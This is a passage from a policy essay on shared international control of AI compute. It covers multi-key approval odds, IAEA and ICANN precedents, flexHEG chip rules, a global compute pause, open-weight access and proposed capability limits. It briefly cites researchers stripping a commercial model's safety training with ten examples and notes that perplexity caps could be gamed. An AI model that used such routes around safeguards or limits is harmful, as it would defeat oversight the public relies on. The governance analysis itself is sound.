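These figures assume that the keyholders decide independently. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that one actor secretly controls all five keys and wants the abusive order, the chance of abuse under the three-key rule rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 5.8 per cent, nearly seven times the earlier figure.

Adding keys barely reduces the risk of an abusive order passing, so the keyholders' independence matters more than their number. With nine keyholders and a five-key rule, independent members would pass an abusive order less than 0.1 per cent of the time, but the 5 per cent chance of common control would keep the total at about 5.1 per cent. Keeping five keyholders and halving the chance of common control would reduce the total to 3.3 per cent.

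Keyholders can lose their independence even if no one steals a key. Five ministries may all answer to one president, and five companies may all need the same government's permission to sell abroad. Honest keyholders can also make the same mistake if they all rely on one intelligence report. For votes to be independent, members would need to be paid by different organizations, answer to different courts and get their information from different sources.

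An actor doesn't need every key to control decisions. If it holds three of five, it can approve anything under a three-key rule. Under a four-key rule, it needs one more signature. If the other two keyholders each have an independent 10 per cent chance of signing, the actor has a 19 per cent chance of getting it.

### Nuclear inspections

Since the 1950s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has checked that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material into weapons. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, explains that the agency's routine inspections follow a programme based on the type of site and the amount of material there, so inspectors don't need to suspect anything to visit. If inspectors lack the information they need, the agency can ask for a special inspection.

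The inspectors establish the facts, but governments decide how to respond. A board of 35 countries votes on whether a country has broken its obligations, and can report it to the United Nations Security Council. The Council can impose binding sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. In February 2006 the board voted 27–3 to report Iran, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. In 2011 the board voted 17–6 to report Syria over a suspected secret reactor, but the Council took no action because Russia and China opposed it. The agency followed the same procedure in both cases, but the outcome depended on what the permanent members wanted.

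Countries can also refuse inspection. North Korea turned down a special inspection in 1993, and in 2003 it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, note that not all states have recognised that withdrawal. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. The five countries it recognises as nuclear powers accept inspections only at sites they volunteer, so the system is not neutral between parties. Under the treaty, most states gave up a weapon that five could keep, in exchange for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of eventual disarmament.

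Even so, sharing control has made the agency's findings more credible. A country can dismiss an accusation from Washington as propaganda more easily than a report from inspectors of many nationalities. Al Ramiah and colleagues consider the treaty the most successful model available, despite its failures, and point out that 191 states have joined it.

An AI body that held the licensing keys for chips could be stronger than the IAEA, because it could stop a cheating state's data centres without asking the Security Council. But anyone who took control of the body would gain the same power. The IAEA's weakness, by contrast, limits the damage that a bad majority on its board could do.

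### The transfer of the internet's naming functions

The best case for neutrality is the 2016 transfer of oversight of the internet's naming functions. Every web address relies on a master list called the root zone, which gives the locations of the servers for endings such as .com and .uk. Before the transfer, ICANN, a California non-profit, processed requests to change the list, a US Commerce Department official authorised each change, and the American company Verisign published the new version.

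That arrangement gave one government a potential veto over a list the whole world used. In 2014 the department announced that it would give up its role, on condition that no government or group of governments took over. Its contract with ICANN ended on 1 October 2016, after critics such as Senator Ted Cruz warned that the transfer would help authoritarian governments censor the internet. The change had no noticeable effect on users. The same staff processed the same requests and Verisign still published the list, but the government no longer had to authorise changes to it.

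ICANN now answers to five groups, which represent internet address registries, managers of country domain endings, organisations concerned with general endings such as .com, ordinary users, and governments. Four of the five groups must agree to remove ICANN's whole board, so governments cannot do it alone.

The arrangement was tested in 2022, when Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's .ru domain after the invasion. ICANN refused within days, saying its purpose was to keep the internet working for everyone. Nobody knows whether the Commerce Department would have authorised the change if it had still been in charge, but it is not known to have used its role to cut off a country before 2016.

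Several factors help explain why so little changed. The new principal wanted nearly the same thing as the old one, because almost everyone who uses the internet benefits from a single reliable list. The list is public, so people would quickly notice if an ending vanished. Twelve independent organisations run the root servers that distribute it, and they could refuse to carry a version they considered illegitimate. The community also had more than two years to agree on the new rules.

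ICANN still has interests of its own, since it gains financially when the domain market expands. In 2012 it received 1,930 applications for new domain endings at $185,000 each, or about $357 million before refunds. American officials can also still put pressure on it. In 2020 it blocked the sale of the .org registry to a private equity firm after California's attorney general urged it to.

Control of a register that gave each AI chip a unique number might be transferred as smoothly, provided the register didn't record who owned the chips. A smooth transfer is less likely for a kill switch, because its purpose is to stop somebody, and members of a shared body may disagree strongly about whom to stop. The owner of a chip that needs the body's signature also cannot switch to another list.

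### Chips with rules that several states must approve

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) are a proposal for AI chips with updatable rules. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), the original memo, describes rules that come from a multilateral process and reach the chips as signed software. According to the memo, a concerted effort could produce convincing prototypes by the end of 2025.

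*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would inspect everything going in and out. The processor could sign a statement such as "this model used less than a certain amount of computation" without revealing the exact figure or the model. It could also enforce rules, for example by blocking the training of a model above a set size unless the model passed safety tests. If someone broke the seal, the device would erase its secret keys, and it might also blow thousands of tiny fuses to destroy the AI chip.

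The power to change those rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. Aarne and Petrie set out a possible procedure for states:

1. Every approver, probably a major state or a bloc of states, must sign a new set of rules.
2. The rules expire after a fixed period, such as three months, and a chip without current rules locks.
3. If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, a majority can extend the old ones.

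The third step is meant to deal with deadlock. Without it, one state could refuse to sign until the others met its demands, while the rules on every chip approached expiry. CoCom's unanimity rule gave each member a similar power over exceptions, but blocking an export did not switch off anyone's computers. In the worst case, a state that had secretly found a way round the limits on its own chips could refuse to sign and let its rivals' chips lock.

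Making extensions too easy creates the opposite problem. If one signature could extend the old rules, a state could publicly agree to stricter ones and secretly keep the old ones running in some of its data centres. With only three approvers, two would be a majority and could threaten to let the rules expire unless the third made concessions. Such threats would be less serious if chips whose rules had expired could still run the small set of uses that Aarne and Petrie would always allow, but early versions of the technology might not support this.

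#### Vetoes for large states

Replacing unanimity with a vote would reduce deadlock but allow a majority to target one member. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly by one country, perhaps to force that country to share its technology. They know of no clear way to guarantee that the rules will be "fully neutral". Even writing a technical rule against future rules that favour particular states is hard, because almost any limit affects some states more than others.

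A large state would therefore want enough votes to block a change. Under a k-of-n rule, that takes n − k + 1 votes, or three when the rule is three of five. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to bargain for vetoes and suggest that smaller states could share one collective vote. Some multinational companies might also have enough leverage to win votes. Each concession would make the body easier to create, but the division of votes would reflect who was powerful during the bargaining.

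Vetoes also affect safety, because if every approver has to agree to a new restriction, the one least worried about AI effectively sets the limit. But a state without a veto might never install the chips in its data centres.

#### Trusting the hardware

Signatures give no protection if one state has hidden a back door in the chip, so Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open for anyone to inspect. Aarne and Petrie add that two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor, and the device would lock unless both processors gave the same answer. Countries outside the blocs could trust the device as long as the two blocs did not collude.

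Factories would also need monitoring. If an attacker slipped 1,000 altered chips into production and inspectors took apart one in every thousand chips, chosen at random, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one altered chip. All this would take years, and the hardware, like most treaty verification tools, is not ready.

### A global compute pause

In September 2025, Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system for stopping very large training runs. It would combine chip licences, registers and checks on cloud customers with caps on advanced chip production. An international body modelled on the IAEA would set limits and send inspectors, while national agencies would do much of the enforcement.

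They do not assume that governments are ready to agree to this. They also admit that developers might split up large training runs to stay under the limit, and that better methods will produce equally capable models with less computation. A committee would therefore have to keep lowering the limit, which would give it continuing power over a very large industry.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, separate building the means to stop from deciding to stop. They want governments to create an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technology for halting dangerous AI work, and they favour using it for a long moratorium. They argue that even people who doubt the need for a halt should want the world to be able to stop if it decides to. They rate this path low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, but medium-risk for locking the world into a bad political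 order. A country that controlled such a system could use it to stop AI development elsewhere while continuing its own.

A pause would also affect states unequally even if everyone obeyed it. Suppose the body banned new training runs above 10²⁵ operations, a figure Al Ramiah and colleagues mention as a possible starting limit. Developers that already had larger models could keep using them, while a country without one could not catch up. A majority might still judge the pause worthwhile, but countries that were behind would have reason to ask for access to existing models in return.

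### The case against restricting access

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argued in April 2026 that restricting access to open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run, may undermine the safety that the restrictions are meant to protect. According to figures Gomes cites, only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the specialised chips that advanced AI needs. Many other countries can get AI by downloading a model or by sending their data to a foreign company. If governments restrict downloads without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects users to move to smuggled chips, unapproved tools and less cautious suppliers, where regulators see less.

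Safeguards can also be weakened in closed models, whose weights are secret. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened the safety training of a commercial OpenAI model with only ten examples, for less than 20 cents. They could do this because the company let customers adjust the model.

The evidence for displacement is suggestive but incomplete. US prosecutors described a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, which shows that people can evade the controls. The controls may still work on balance, because smuggled chips cost more and are harder to get. Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce some extreme risks.

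Gomes would shift control from the models to the chips that run them, starting with three rules. Chips would log large training runs, the most capable models would run only on verified systems that prevent unauthorised copies, and chips would slow down if they missed regular compliance checks. The second rule fits awkwardly with the rest of the argument, because a model that nobody may copy without authorisation is not open in the usual sense.

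Gomes also notes that such controls could entrench powerful companies. If Nvidia owned the only system for proving that a chip obeyed the rules, rival chipmakers would need its permission to enter the market. Gomes therefore wants an open standard for the part that checks compliance, so that any manufacturer could build a compatible chip, though companies could still patent their own designs. Several parties would also have to authorise any decision to slow or disable chips, so that no single government or company could use the system against its rivals.

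#### Who answers for a shared decision?

When several parties decide together, each can blame the others. If three of five states mistakenly vote to stop a hospital's chips, voters in each of the three can remove only their own government. Under a single government, the hospital would at least know whom to sue, but here it may have nobody to sue, because international organisations usually have immunity in national courts.

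Gomes proposes seats for civil society groups, which could read tamper-evident logs of all decisions and challenge any of them before an independent panel. Publishing each member's vote would also help. Gomes also proposes sunset clauses, under which a rule lapses unless the body renews it. These prevent forgotten restrictions from staying in force, but they give members who dislike a rule another chance to block it. If renewal required a unanimous vote, one state could end a restriction that all the others still considered necessary.

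### Who should set limits on AI?

In late November 2026, OpenAI's leaders suggested that AI companies should agree on limits. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would need safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

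OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested one measure, perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next words or word fragments. A lower score means better prediction. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls perplexity a good candidate for one such measure.

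Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But Kaplan warned that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so a limit on perplexity would encourage companies to put more effort into that stage and would be easy to game. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, gives an idea of how much progress perplexity misses. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, scores on an index of capabilities rose about 52 per cent as fast as the best open-weight scores overall. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies, but if it does, capping perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress.

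As Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea, each company would adopt the common limits and commit not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. This would not be threshold approval, because no company would need another's signature to continue. If each of five companies had a 10 per cent chance of crossing a limit too early, the chance that at least one did would be 41 per cent, the same as when one key is enough. The real risk could be higher, because once one company crossed, the others would have a commercial reason to follow.

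Companies know more than anyone else about what their models can do, and they could agree on limits faster than governments could negotiate a treaty. But they have common interests that the public may not share. A limit set just above everyone's current models would not require them to change anything, while one that was expensive to meet could keep out newcomers. In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* argued that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, but admitted that the company did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this, and an agreement among companies would not provide one.

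Britain wants governments to take the lead. On the day OpenAI published its proposal, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced plans for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public and is kept from bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute will draft standards for the other countries to discuss. Writing the first draft gives Britain some influence over the result, even if all the countries' votes count equally.

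Burnham says elected governments should shape AI's future, but some G20 members do not hold free elections. The G20 also works by consensus, has no inspectors, and cannot force a member to keep a promise. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of the United States and China, and either could block it. Delay would also hold up a dedicated AI law in Britain, since Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek an international agreement first. If the G20 did agree, the American and Chinese governments would have to enforce the guardrails against their own leading companies, and each would worry that the other was being more lenient.
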